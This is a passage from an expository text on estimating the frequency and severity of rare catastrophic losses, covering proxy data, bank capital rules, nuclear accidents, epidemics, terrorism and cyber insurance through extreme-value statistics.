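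Banks face a version of this problem when they use a share index as a stand-in for single shares or funds, for example to decide how much to discount shares that a borrower has pledged. *Common validation techniques for risk proxies found wanting*, a Risk.net news story, reported research that tested three ways of checking such proxies. The kappa coefficient and the paired t-test failed to gauge tail risk properly, and only the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test passed. The t-test compares average returns, so an index and a share with the same average will pass even if they crash very differently. Kappa measures how much more often than chance two series fall into the same category, but ignores how far apart they are within it.

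The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative curves, but it is a weak check on rare losses. With 250 daily returns in each series, the gap must usually be about 12 percentage points to reject a proxy. If real losses exceed the proxy's 1-in-100 level on one day in 19, the gap at that level is only about 4 points. The test also ignores timing, so shuffling the proxy's returns would not change the result. Prorokowski, Deev and Prorokowski (2020), in *Testing risk proxies for financial collateral haircuts*, still recommend the test, but alongside other checks. These include Harrell's C, which measures how well a model ranks items by risk, and a direct comparison of how the proxies react to extreme events.

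With enough extreme observations, an analyst can measure tail dependence and use it. Ahmed and Einmahl (2018), in *Improved estimation of the extreme value index using related variables*, correct the tail estimate of a short series with a longer related one. They start from Hill's estimator, which takes the k largest losses and averages how far their logarithms lie above that of the next largest. The result, γ, is one divided by the tail index, so a higher γ means a heavier tail. In the simplest case their corrected estimate is

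γ̂_Y = γ_Y + R · (γ_Y / Γ_X) · (Γ_X − γ_X),

where R is the tail dependence, γ_Y and γ_X come from the shared years, and Γ_X comes from the whole of the long record. This has the same form as Stambaugh's correction of the average, with R in place of the correlation. If R is zero, the longer series adds nothing, and Ahmed and Einmahl advise looking for a better one.

In theory, filling in the missing years reduces the variance by (1 − q)·R², where q is the share of the long record that the short one covers. If the short record covers half of the long one and R is 0.8, the reduction is 32%. In Ahmed and Einmahl's simulations the reduction ranged from 9% to 57%, but their smallest sample had 500 shared observations, 50 of them in the tail.

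They also applied the method to earthquakes, using 330 financial losses from 1993 to 2017 and the energy of earthquakes since 1940. The estimate of γ fell slightly, from 1.504 to 1.465, which lowered the loss expected about once in 25 years from $130bn to $113bn. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the largest loss in the data, $36bn, and nobody can tell which is closer to the truth, so the evidence for the method comes from the simulations.

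### What bank rules require when data are missing

International bank regulators have had to decide when a proxy is good enough. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank that calculates its own capital needs for trading must test every price or rate that affects its positions. To pass, each one needs either at least 24 real prices a year, with at least four in every 90-day period, or at least 100 real prices over the past 12 months, counting no more than one a day.

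Passing this test is not enough, because proxies must also resemble what they represent and their use must be limited. The choice of data must not understate volatility, which seems to rule out filling gaps with regression values alone. The coefficients linking a factor to its proxy must come from data. If a bank sets them by judgement, it should generally treat the factor as non-modellable.

The capital chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank to hold extra capital for each risk factor with too little data to model, called a non-modellable factor. The capital must cover a stress scenario at least as prudent as the model's standard for other factors, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes during a period of stress. If the supervisor rejects the bank's scenario, the bank must assume the maximum possible loss. A bank can reduce the charge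 by modelling a well-documented index and treating only the gap between the index and the real factor as non-modellable. In effect, it then holds separate capital for the scatter around a fitted line.

The rules also include a proxy estimate. Banks must measure losses in the worst 12 months since at least 2007, but many of today's instruments did not exist then. The Basel Committee lets them use a reduced set of factors with long histories, as long as this set yields at least 75% of the full model's losses today. Banks then scale up the result, so if the reduced set yields 80% of today's losses, they multiply its crisis losses by 1/0.80, or 1.25. This again assumes a constant slope, meaning that the missing factors would have added the same proportion in the crisis as they do today.

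Regulators are still phasing these rules in. *EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years* (Avcioglu, 2026) reported that the European Commission had adopted temporary adjustments for 2027 to 2029, subject to review by the European Parliament and the Council. The adjustments include a multiplier that offsets the rules' effect on banks' capital. Risk managers expect a later revision to increase the use of internal models only slightly, according to *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026).

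### When the records do not overlap

Every formula so far estimates the relationship between the two series from the years they share. When they share very few years, using the older series can make the estimate worse than leaving it out. With three shared years, two unrelated normal series will show a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 about half the time.

An overlap between two series also doesn't help if they are only weakly correlated. Portfolio Optimizer cites an analysis by the investment firm Two Sigma that found no substantial correlation between Bitcoin's returns and those of other currencies or any major commodity. There may therefore be no older series to fill in the years before Bitcoin's price record begins.

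In the running example, the three years of overlap are not useful because the new risk had no losses above $1bn in them. Its average and standard deviation are both zero, so regression gives a slope of zero and fills the proxy's 37 earlier years with zeros. Adding noise, recycling residuals or using MOVE.1 would also give zeros, since they all take their scale from the new risk's own variation. An analyst who then applied the rule of three would be counting 37 loss-free years that were never observed, and would get an upper bound of 3/40, or 0.075 a year, which is a quarter of the proxy's rate.

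Hydrologists have a partial solution for rivers without a gauge. Hirsch mentions methods that estimate such a river's flow from a neighbouring river's record, using coefficients from a regional regression. The regression uses data from many gauged rivers to relate flow to the characteristics of their basins. This assumes that the ungauged river follows the regional pattern. To copy this approach for a new technology, an analyst would need many earlier technologies with known loss rates, each paired with a proxy, and some reason to think that the new technology follows the same pattern.

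Without such a collection, the analyst has to write

λ_new = c · λ_proxy

and choose c. A value of 1 gives 0.30 severe losses a year in the running example, and a value of 0.1 gives 0.03. The three loss-free years can barely tell these apart. A bank that chose such a coefficient by judgement would generally have to treat the factor as non-modellable. Carrying over the proxy's rate unchanged is no way around this, because it sets c to 1 by judgement.

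## Adjusting old events for changes in exposure, safeguards and reporting

Forty years ago, prices were lower, fewer people or machines were at risk, and operators worked under different rules. Analysts therefore adjust old losses to present conditions before using them to estimate the current rate. They correct the number of events for changes in exposure and for missing reports, and the size of each event for changes in prices and wealth. Often nobody has measured these changes, but when someone has, the corrections are simple arithmetic.

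### Exposure, prices and wealth

To restate a frequency, the analyst divides the number of past losses by the exposure that produced them and multiplies by the exposure now:

λ_now = (N / Σ v_t) · v_now,

where N is the number of losses in the record and v_t is the exposure in year t. Suppose that exposure to an older risk rose steadily from 1 unit to 3 over 40 years, during which there were 12 losses. They came from 80 unit-years, which gives 0.15 losses per unit-year. At the present 3 units, that is 0.45 a year, half as much again as the plain average of 0.30.

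The running example holds the proxy's exposure constant, so its rate stays at 0.30 losses a year, but the expected number of losses from the new risk also depends on the new risk's own exposure. If that exposure equals the proxy's and each unit is equally dangerous, the expected number in three years is 3 × 0.30 = 0.9, and the chance of at least one loss is 59%. If the new risk comes from a technology that spreads quickly, as AI has, exposure might instead be 1, 2 and 4 times the proxy's level in the three years. The expected number is then 7 × 0.30 = 2.1, and the chance of at least one loss is 88%. The chance of three years without a loss is therefore 41% if exposure is constant but only 12% if it grows this way. Three loss-free years are somewhat stronger evidence that the new risk is safer per unit when exposure has grown, though 12% is still above the usual 5% threshold for rejecting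 equal danger.

If the danger per unit also changes steadily, the analyst can add a trend:

λ_t = v_t · exp(β₀ + β₁ · t).

A β₁ of −0.05 means the rate per unit falls by about 5% a year. Poisson regression estimates both coefficients by finding the values that make the observed yearly counts most probable.

Analysts restate an old loss in today's terms by multiplying it by the rise in prices since then and, if the same event would now destroy more property, by the rise in real wealth at risk. This also changes which events count as severe. At 3% annual inflation, a loss of $1bn today corresponds to $307m 40 years ago. With a tail index of 1.2, losses above $307m are about four times as frequent as losses above $1bn. An analyst who counts only losses that exceeded $1bn in the money of the time will therefore find about a quarter of the relevant events at the start of the record and all of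 them at the end, so the risk will seem to be growing when only prices have risen.

Exposure growth should be counted only once, in either severity or frequency. More houses on a coast make each hurricane more expensive but don't cause more hurricanes, so the adjustment belongs in severity. More reactors create more opportunities for accidents of about the same cost, so the adjustment belongs in frequency. The catastrophe models that Reiss describes go further than restating old events by applying simulated events to an insurer's current portfolio. They account for changes in insured values, protective features that owners have added, and how close together the insured properties are.

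### Events that nobody recorded

If only a share p_t of the events in year t entered the record, the corrected rate per unit of exposure is

N_t / (p_t · v_t).

If half the losses in a period went unrecorded, each recorded loss counts as two. But p_t, the share of losses that were recorded, is hard to estimate. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* uses 5,338 Chinese epidemic records spanning about 2,500 years. Only 247 date from before the Ming dynasty began in 1368, roughly 13 a century, compared with about 690 a century from the Ming and 1,200 from the Qing. Better documentation may explain part of this rise, as the paper acknowledges, but the record counts alone are not enough to determine how much.

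Comparing two independent lists that could include the same events gives an estimate of p_t. Suppose an archive has 30 accidents, a newspaper reported 20, and 15 appear in both. The newspaper reported half of the archive's accidents, and if it also reported half of all accidents, there were 40 in total. This estimate is probably too low, because large accidents tend to appear in both lists and small ones in neither.

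Another approach is to count only events large enough that even the early record should include nearly all of them. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, analysed only nuclear accidents that cost at least $20m in 2013 dollars, since smaller ones often go unreported. Even so, the recorded rate from 1980 to 2014 was three times as high in North America as in Western Europe. They searched newspaper articles in English, which may explain some of that difference.

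Small events are the most likely to be missing from records, so poor reporting makes a risk seem rarer, and its typical loss larger, than it really was. As reporting improves, a risk that hasn't changed will seem to become more frequent and milder. Counting only events above a higher loss threshold reduces this distortion but leaves fewer events to analyse. Newer collections, such as AI incident databases, also have gaps.

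### Changes without a known factor

Changes in exposure are easier to measure and correct for than changes in safeguards or reporting, because people count reactors, flights and users whether or not anything goes wrong.

Industries often improve their safeguards after a disaster. The nuclear industry, for example, introduced full control-room simulators and new emergency instructions after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. If engineers can test a safeguard, they may be able to supply a correction for the older losses. If leaks caused 4 of the proxy's 12 losses and a new valve stops nine out of ten such leaks, the analyst can count those 4 losses as 0.4, which reduces the total to 8.4. The effects of better training or more careful management are rarely tested, so the analyst has to judge them. The dispute over Fouchier's laboratory precautions showed how much the estimate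 can depend on such judgements.

Even a tested adjustment factor for a safeguard is unreliable when losses come from deliberate attacks, because attackers look for whatever the safeguard doesn't cover. Reinforced cockpit doors make it harder to repeat the hijackings of September 2001. But counting the hijackings the doors would have prevented doesn't show how often attackers will now use bombs or drones.

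New links between victims lead to accumulation, which can change the size of losses without changing the average yearly loss. Multiplying the old frequency by a correction factor can't account for this change. For example, 100 firms might run separate computer systems, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10m failure. Forty years of records would contain about 40 failures, hardly any in the same week. If all the firms move to one supplier with the same 1% chance of failure, the average yearly loss is still $10m, but it now comes from a $1bn loss about once a century.

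A rate can also change suddenly, after a new law, a war or a redesign. An analyst who knows when the change happened can discard the earlier years, but may then have too few left to estimate the new rate. If nobody has noticed the change, the average will mix the old and new rates and may not be close to either.

### Nuclear accidents

Dividing the number of events by exposure does not adjust for changes in safeguards or reporting. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts 10 core melts, or one per 1,900 reactor-years. At about 450 reactor-years of operation per year, that rate would mean a core melt roughly every four years. But most of the 10 happened in the industry's early years, many of them at experimental research reactors, so the rate depends heavily on which years the analyst includes.

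Wheatley and colleagues used a broader record of 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014, at reactors and elsewhere in the fuel cycle. They restated costs in 2013 dollars and added $6m for each death. They fitted the trend formula above to the yearly number of accidents costing at least $20m, using the number of operating reactors as the exposure. The fitted rate fell by almost 5% a year, from about 16 accidents per 1,000 reactors in 1970 to about 2 in 2014.

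A model with a break at Chernobyl in 1986 fitted better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. In this model, the rate fell by more than half at the break, with no statistically significant trend before or after it. If the steady decline continued to 2030, the rate would fall to about 0.8 accidents per 1,000 reactors a year. If the rate has instead been flat since Chernobyl, it is still about 3, the level given in the final version of the study, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017).

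Severity also changed. The median cost fell from $283m for the 44 accidents before 1980 to $77m for the 59 after, but the later losses had a much heavier tail. Their tail index was about 0.55, so doubling a loss threshold in the tail reduced the frequency of losses above it by only about a third. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a 1.5% chance of a difference at least this large if the distribution had not changed. This probably overstates the evidence for a change, because Wheatley and colleagues had already seen an apparent change around 1980 in a plot of the same data.

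They suggest that reforms after Three Mile Island prevented moderate accidents but not extreme ones. In a shorter account, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), they also think it plausible that operators began reporting more events. That could explain part of the fall in the median, but not the fall in frequency, since better reporting adds events to the record. The heavy tail depends on very few accidents. In the 2017 version, Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

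The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) gives a more favourable account, in which safety improved with each generation of reactor design. It compares how often each generation's reactors would suffer core damage and release large amounts of radiation. The accident record comes mostly from second-generation reactors, so it can't show whether the newest designs are as safe as this comparison suggests.

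A proxy estimate may need separate corrections for frequency and severity. A prediction of later accidents based on the record up to 1979 would have overestimated their number but underestimated the severity of the largest. Multiplying the old frequency by a safety factor would have corrected only the expected number of accidents.

### Four centuries of epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) allowed the frequency of epidemics to change over time but kept severity fixed. They collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of which had usable death tolls. They excluded later epidemics from the severity analysis because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics ended. To compare epidemics across centuries, they divided each death toll by the epidemic's duration and the world population at the time, which gave an intensity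 in deaths per thousand people per year.

A single curve with a tail index of 0.71 fitted intensities across almost four orders of magnitude. The yearly number of epidemics, however, varied ninefold. Marani and colleagues therefore combined the fixed curve with the number of epidemics in each 20-year window:

P(no epidemic above i in a year) ≈ (1/20) · Σ P(i)^(n_j),

where P(i) is the chance that an epidemic stays at or below intensity i, and n_j is the number of epidemics in year j.

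The yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza ranged from 0.11% to 0.89%, depending on the period. The return period was 181 years around 1918 and is about 880 years at the 2000–2019 rate. A conventional model with a constant rate gave 235 years. If diseases began to emerge three times as often, which Marani and colleagues consider possible as people alter the environment, the return period would fall to 292 years.

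These figures come from *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, which the journal published in 2023. Marani and colleagues originally reported a present return period of 400 years, with a 95% interval of 332 to 489. They calculated the interval by randomly changing each historical intensity by up to 50%, so it allowed for errors in old death tolls and durations but not for other mistakes. The corrected estimate is far outside that interval.

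The fixed severity curve is also questionable. The present estimate combines the number of epidemics in an age of vaccines and antibiotics with the severity of epidemics before 1945. If medicine has made epidemics less deadly as well as less common, the estimated average gap of 880 years is too short. Gaps in reporting could also make it too short. Marani and colleagues argue that changes in monitoring mostly affect the early part of the record and leave recent counts reliable, but the severity curve comes from the older part. If small epidemics are missing there, the curve will overstate the share of extreme ones.

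### The hydrologists' dispute

Water engineers have argued about when to abandon the stationarity assumption. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued that climate change had made it unsuitable as the default for planning. Their co-authors included Hirsch, whose methods for extending river records rely on a stable relationship between two rivers. The question mattered because the world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, much of it meant to last for decades.

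Serinaldi and Kilsby replied in *Stationarity is undead* (2015), which re-examined three published studies of American rivers and added confidence intervals to the estimates. They concluded that when analysts choose a trend only because it fits the data, uncertainty about the form of the trend can cancel any gain in accuracy. A trend model must also hold for the whole future life of a dam or bridge, so they wanted evidence of a well-defined mechanism behind the trend. Without that evidence, they preferred a stationary model that allows for uncertainty, including the clustering of wet or dry years.

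Long records give some support to this caution. According to *Risks from dismissing stationarity*, they contain local trends everywhere, but these trends do not continue in one direction. An analyst with only 40 years of data could mistake part of a slow fluctuation for a permanent change. In *Have trends changed over time?*, Griffin, Vesuviano and Stewart (2019) varied the observation period to test how it affects trends in British river floods.

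Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*, recommend that engineers who know how a river basin has changed, such as how much of it has become urban, include that change in the model. If they don't know, they should treat the unknown characteristics as random and use a stationary model. This doesn't refute Milly and colleagues, since a warming climate is a known mechanism, but engineers can know that the climate is warming without knowing how it affects floods at a particular bridge.

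### Why a dozen events cannot settle the matter

A statistical test has little chance of detecting a change in the loss rate from so small a record. Suppose the analyst splits the proxy's 40 years in half. If the rate was constant, each of the 12 losses was equally likely to fall in either half. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur by chance 15% of the time, so the analyst needs at least 10 to 2 to reject a constant rate at the 5% level. If the rate had halved between the two periods, the test would detect the change only 18% of the time. It would miss a fall to a quarter of the original rate 44% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a halving requires about 70 losses, or more than 230 years of records at 0.30 losses a year.

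Fitting a trend anyway has a cost. For n events spread evenly over T years, the standard error of the fitted slope is approximately

√12 / (T · √n).

With 12 events in 40 years, the standard error of a fitted trend is 2.5 percentage points a year. If the rate is assumed constant, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. With a fitted trend, that factor rises to 3.1 for the rate at the end of the record and 4.8 for the rate ten years later. Fitting a trend reduces the expected squared error of the log rate only if the true rate has been changing by more than about 2.5% a year, or by a factor of 2.7 over 40 years.

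This supports Serinaldi and Kilsby's advice for short records, but a failure to detect change is not evidence that the rate was constant. In the running example, the analyst can keep the estimate of 0.30 and widen its interval. If a twofold shift in the rate, in either direction, is treated as one standard deviation, the 95% interval expands from 0.16–0.52 to about 0.07–1.3 losses a year. The factor of two is a judgement, and 12 losses are too few to test whether it is large enough.

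## Extrapolating from smaller losses to losses never seen

In the running example, the tail index is 1.2, so the largest of the proxy's 12 losses above $1bn would typically be about $11bn. Analysts estimate how often far larger losses, such as $100bn, will occur by fitting a curve to the recorded losses and extending it past the largest one.

### Why the curve comes from one family

In the 1970s the mathematicians James Pickands, Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan proved that there is less choice of curve than one might expect. Take almost any distribution that statisticians use for losses, discard every loss below a threshold u, and record the excess y of each remaining loss over u. As u rises, the distribution of the excesses approaches

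P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This is the generalised Pareto distribution. The number σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets the shape of the curve.

The result holds because an analyst can always raise the threshold again. If the excesses over $1bn follow the limiting curve, the excesses over $10bn must follow the same kind of curve with a different scale. Only the generalised Pareto family has this property.

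The case that matters most for catastrophes is a tail of the form P(X > x) = x^(−α) · ℓ(x), where ℓ is a function that changes very slowly. Multiplying the threshold by ten then gives

P(X > 10u) / P(X > u) = 10^(−α) · ℓ(10u)/ℓ(u).

If ℓ is a logarithm, the last factor is 2 when u is 10, but only 1.11 when u is a billion. At high thresholds this factor is close to 1, so the result depends almost entirely on the power.

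A positive ξ gives a power law with tail index α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the curve falls exponentially, and if ξ is negative, losses have a maximum. In the running example, α is 1.2, so ξ is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. When σ equals ξu, the formula reduces to (x/u)^(−α), the plain power law used so far.

The theorem describes a limit, and it doesn't give a threshold above which the approximation is good enough. For example, a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses are normally distributed, has ξ = 0 in the limit, but it can look just like a power law over the range of a real record.

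### What the index means and how analysts estimate it

In a power law with an index α above 1, the average loss above the threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold. With an index of 1.2 and a threshold of $1bn, the average is $6bn, and 40% of it comes from losses above $100bn. Most 40-year records will contain no such loss, so their averages will be too low. At an index of 1 or less the average is infinite, so the average of a record tends to keep growing as the record gets longer.

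Tail indices near 1 occur in insurance. In *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, Albrecher and Beirlant (2025) discuss marine liability claims with a ξ between 0.8 and 1.1 (a tail index between about 0.9 and 1.25). They question whether the average claim is finite.

With a fixed threshold u, Hill's estimator gives the index as

α̂ = n / Σ ln(x_i / u).

If the 12 logarithms in the running example add up to 10, the index is 12/10 = 1.2. The frequency of a $100bn loss is then 0.30 × 100^(−1.2) = 0.0012 a year, or about once in 840 years.

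The standard error of the index is roughly α/√n, or 0.35 with 12 losses. This error has little effect just above the threshold and a large one far beyond it:

| Tail index | Loss above $10bn | Loss above $100bn | Loss above $1tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (one standard error lower) | once in 24 years | once in 170 years | once in 1,200 years |
| 1.20 (estimate) | once in 53 years | once in 840 years | once in 13,000 years |
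| 1.55 (one standard error higher) | once in 118 years | once in 4,200 years | once in 149,000 years |

The range is fivefold at $10bn and 25-fold at $100bn. It covers only one standard error either way, so the true index will lie outside it about a third of the time. The proxy's overall rate of 0.30 is less uncertain, with a 95% interval that extends a factor of about 1.8 either way.

A single event can change the estimate a lot. If the 40 years had also included one loss of $100bn, the index would fall to 0.89 and the return period to about 185 years. The estimator also tends to overestimate the index in small samples. The standard correction, which multiplies the index by (n − 1)/n when the threshold is fixed in advance, lowers it from 1.2 to 1.1 and the return period from 840 years to about 530.

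### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold includes more losses and so reduces the standard error. If the power law in the running example also applied to losses as small as $100m, the record would have about 190 losses, and the one-standard-error range for a $100bn loss would shrink from 25-fold to just over threefold. But losses of $100m may follow a different curve from larger ones, in which case the estimate will be wrong despite its narrower range.

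Actuaries often choose the threshold by eye. Ortega (2016), in *Parameters for a Loss Distribution*, works through 1,537 insurance claims. He recommends plotting the average excess over each possible threshold, which rises in a straight line if the tail follows a Pareto distribution. He also plots the share of claims above each size on logarithmic scales and looks for the point where the curve becomes straight. He chooses a threshold of 50,000, which about 5% of the claims exceed.

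Ortega then tries several values of ξ. He rejects 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, but finds that 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 all fit fairly well. These give an expected largest claim of 277,000, 304,000 and 358,000 respectively, while the largest claim in the data was 510,060. The estimates differ more for larger, rarer claims. Using his parameters, one claim in 100,000 would exceed about 1.1 million if ξ is 0.30, and about 2.0 million if ξ is 0.40.

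Many automatic rules make the choice of threshold repeatable. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) cites methods including cross-validation and Bayesian measures of surprise. A common rule picks the threshold that gives the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap between the data and the fitted curve. The gap widens when the threshold is so low that it includes losses that don't follow the curve, or so high that few losses remain and chance has a larger effect.

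### Could smaller attacks have predicted 11 September?

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) applied this rule to a much larger record than most analysts have. They took 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the 11 September 2001 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people by their count. The largest remaining attack, the 2007 truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500. They then used the remaining attacks to calculate the probability of at least one attack the size of 11 September.

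To allow for chance variation in the record, they used a bootstrap, drawing 10,000 new data sets at random from the original, with replacement, and fitting a curve to each. For each curve they computed 1 − F(x)^n, where F(x) is the chance that an attack in the tail kills fewer than x people and n is the number of attacks in the tail. They repeated this with two other types of curve, a lognormal and a stretched exponential, both of which eventually fall faster than any power law.

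| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold chosen afresh each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law above 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential above 10 deaths | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal above 10 deaths | 11% | 6–17% |

Under the power law above 10 deaths, the chance that any one deadly attack would be this large was only 0.000027. Over 13,274 attacks, that makes an expected 0.36 events and hence a 30% chance of at least one. The tail index was about 1.4. (Clauset and Woodard give 2.4, but that exponent describes the density of attacks at each size, which falls one power faster than the number above it.)

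The data did not show which curve was right. The power law passed its goodness-of-fit test, and likelihood-ratio tests, which compare how probable each curve makes the data, found no significant difference between it and either alternative. The choice of curve changed the answer threefold, even though about 1,100 attacks had killed at least ten people, nearly a hundred times as many events as in the running example, and the extrapolation went less than six times beyond the largest remaining attack.

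Clauset and Woodard conclude that 11 September was not a statistical outlier. This is well supported, because no version of their analysis made the attack very improbable, but the 11–35% range is too narrow to cover their own results. Fitting each type of weapon separately gave 56%, and fitting only attacks in which the attacker and the target came from different countries gave 48%. The chance of a large international attack can't exceed the chance of a large attack of any kind, so at least one of the fitted curves must be wrong in the tail.

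For 2012 to 2021, they forecast a chance of 4–12% if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% if there were 2,000, and 64–94% if there were 10,000. The forecast therefore depended more on the number of attacks than on the choice of curve. That number had risen about twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Paddock (2013) reports in *Editorial* that discussants of the study questioned both the model for rare events and the assumption that attacks are independent draws from one distribution. Clauset and Woodard defend the approach in their *Rejoinder* (2014), arguing that the worldwide distribution of attack sizes is so smooth that much less severe attacks may well yield accurate estimates for large ones. The smoothness is evidence for this within the range of the data. Using small attacks to predict ones larger than any in the data requires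 assuming that the small ones are relevant, just as borrowing from another industry does.

### Cyber catastrophes and "cyber kittens"

In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) set out to estimate the frequency of cyber catastrophes, which they define as incidents with several victims and total economic losses of at least $1bn. An existing list had only 24 events above $800m in about 30 years, including six in the last decade, so they added smaller incidents with several victims, which they call cyber kittens.

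They found these in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model, Google's Gemini, to classify each claim from its description as an isolated loss or one with a shared cause, and to identify that cause. This identified more than 150 smaller events, linked to over 5,000 claims. The claims also covered four known catastrophes: the MOVEit data breaches, the attacks on Change Healthcare and CDK Global, and the outage after a faulty CrowdStrike update.

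Henderson and colleagues checked by hand 300 claims labelled as having a shared cause and 300 labelled as isolated. They found four errors in the first group and none in the second. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the isolated claims could still belong to shared events. That could be many claims, but the study does not report the total number of isolated claims.

Henderson and colleagues estimated the size of each event from the number of organisations that filed a claim, giving each claim more weight in years with fewer claims. They could not use the claim amounts directly because policies cap what an insurer pays and the figures in unsettled claims are provisional.

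The resulting victim counts fitted a power law with a tail index of 0.74, so an event ten times larger is 10^0.74, or about 5.5, times rarer. The study's summary gives a range of five to seven times. The goodness-of-fit test gave a p-value of 0.52, meaning that about half of the artificial data sets drawn from the fitted curve matched their own fitted curves less closely than the real data matched theirs. A lognormal curve and a power law with an exponential cutoff both fitted slightly better, though not significantly. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

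They then fitted power laws to 10,000 bootstrap samples and averaged the return periods:

| Size relative to MOVEit | Mean return period | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 | 206 years | 621 years |
| 250 | 474 years | 1,904 years |
| 1,000 | 906 years | 4,486 years |

To convert this to dollars, they put the cost of MOVEit at $2bn, rounding up the $1.7bn estimate for CrowdStrike, the costliest of the four catastrophes. An event 100 times as large would then cost $200bn. They published an estimate of one $100bn–$250bn loss roughly every 206 years, which they describe as catastrophic but not extraordinary for insurers. Five natural disasters have each cost over $100bn in the last 20 years.

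The 206-year figure is too long even if the curves are right, because it is an average of return periods rather than yearly frequencies. In the running example, return periods of 170 and 4,200 years average about 2,200 years. But if both are equally likely, the yearly frequency is the average of 1/170 and 1/4,200, or once in about 330 years. Applying the fitted index of 0.74 to the 4.2-year figure gives a return period of about 130 years for an event 100 times the size of MOVEit, and averaging the frequencies would probably give a shorter one.

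The last row of the table also looks wrong. The mean return period rises 7.4-fold as the loss grows from 10 to 100 times the size of MOVEit. If the same power laws produced every row, the next tenfold increase in size would raise it at least another 7.4-fold, to over 1,500 years.

### Testing the steps of the cyber estimate

The historical list provides a partial check on the fitted curves, which predict a loss ten times the size of MOVEit about once in 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1bn, the list contains nine losses of $10bn or more between 1998 and 2026. If the curves were right, the chance of nine or more in that period would be about one in a million.

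Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the listed losses date from 1998 to 2004, and that only three of the nine events came later (they print 2025, evidently for 2005). Measured against CrowdStrike's $1.7bn loss, only one later event was ten times as large. So the curve fits the record if the early years are excluded. Excluding them may be reasonable, but the claims data from 2020 to 2024 can't show whether such years will return.

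The estimate also assumes that small and large events come from the same process. The four catastrophes support this to some extent, since all four are among the ten events with the most victims and lie on the same fitted curve as the rest. They provide little evidence about an event 100 times larger. A supplier's failure can harm only its customers and those who depend on them, but a self-spreading program may reach companies with no supplier in common.

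Victim counts are a rough stand-in for losses. The three events with the most victims were all catastrophes, but CDK Global ranked only seventh, and CrowdStrike, the most expensive, ranked third. If an event's loss is proportional to its number of victims raised to a power b, the tail index for losses is 0.74/b. Four events with known losses are too few to estimate b. If b is 0.8, meaning that large events cost less per victim, the index is 0.93 and a loss 100 times MOVEit's occurs about once in 300 years. If b is 1.2, meaning that they cost more per victim, the index is 0.62 and such a loss occurs about once in 70 years.

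All the indices in this comparison are below 1, as are those for the study's five- to sevenfold range, which run from 0.70 to 0.85. An index below 1 means that the average loss is infinite unless something limits the losses, so no finite premium would cover the expected cost of an unlimited policy. Henderson and colleagues don't address this when they argue that cyber risk is more acceptable to insurers than people think.

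A ceiling on losses makes the average finite, but the average depends heavily on the ceiling. With an index of 0.74, events above $2bn cost an average of $20bn if losses stop at $200bn, $41bn if they stop at $2tn, and $79bn if they stop at $20tn. An insurer can write a ceiling into its policies, but a government can't do the same if it would have to deal with the whole loss.

Albrecher and Beirlant describe two ways to build limits into the curve. Truncation cuts it off at a maximum, such as the value of all the buildings in an area. They report an analysis of yearly German flood losses from 1980 to 2013 in which the 15 largest values bend away from the power law, and estimate a maximum of 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings. Tempering lets the curve fall faster at large sizes without a fixed maximum:

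P(X > x) = c · x^(−α) · e^(−(βx)^τ).

The parameters β and τ set where the faster fall begins and how steep it is. Henderson and colleagues suggest that defensive reactions limit cyber losses, which would fit a tempered distribution. When the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, for example, companies it had not yet reached switched off their computers. But estimating β requires data on losses large enough for such reactions to have limited them, and a pure power law fits the claims from 2020 to 2024 about as well as one with a cutoff.

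### One set of cyber losses, many indices

*Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) shows how much the estimated tail index depends on the estimator. The study applied several estimators to the same commercial database of cyber losses, industry by industry. For finance and insurance, the main estimators gave tail indices between 0.11 and 0.28, while one based on a different mathematical principle gave 0.008, with a standard error larger than the estimate.

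Even the main estimates are hard to believe for large losses. The study fitted these power laws from the smallest loss in each industry upwards, which for finance was apparently $10. With an index of 0.11, a curve starting at $10 implies that about 14% of recorded losses in finance exceed $1bn. With an index of 0.28, the share is 0.6%. The methods therefore disagree partly because the study fitted a tail curve to losses that are not in the tail.

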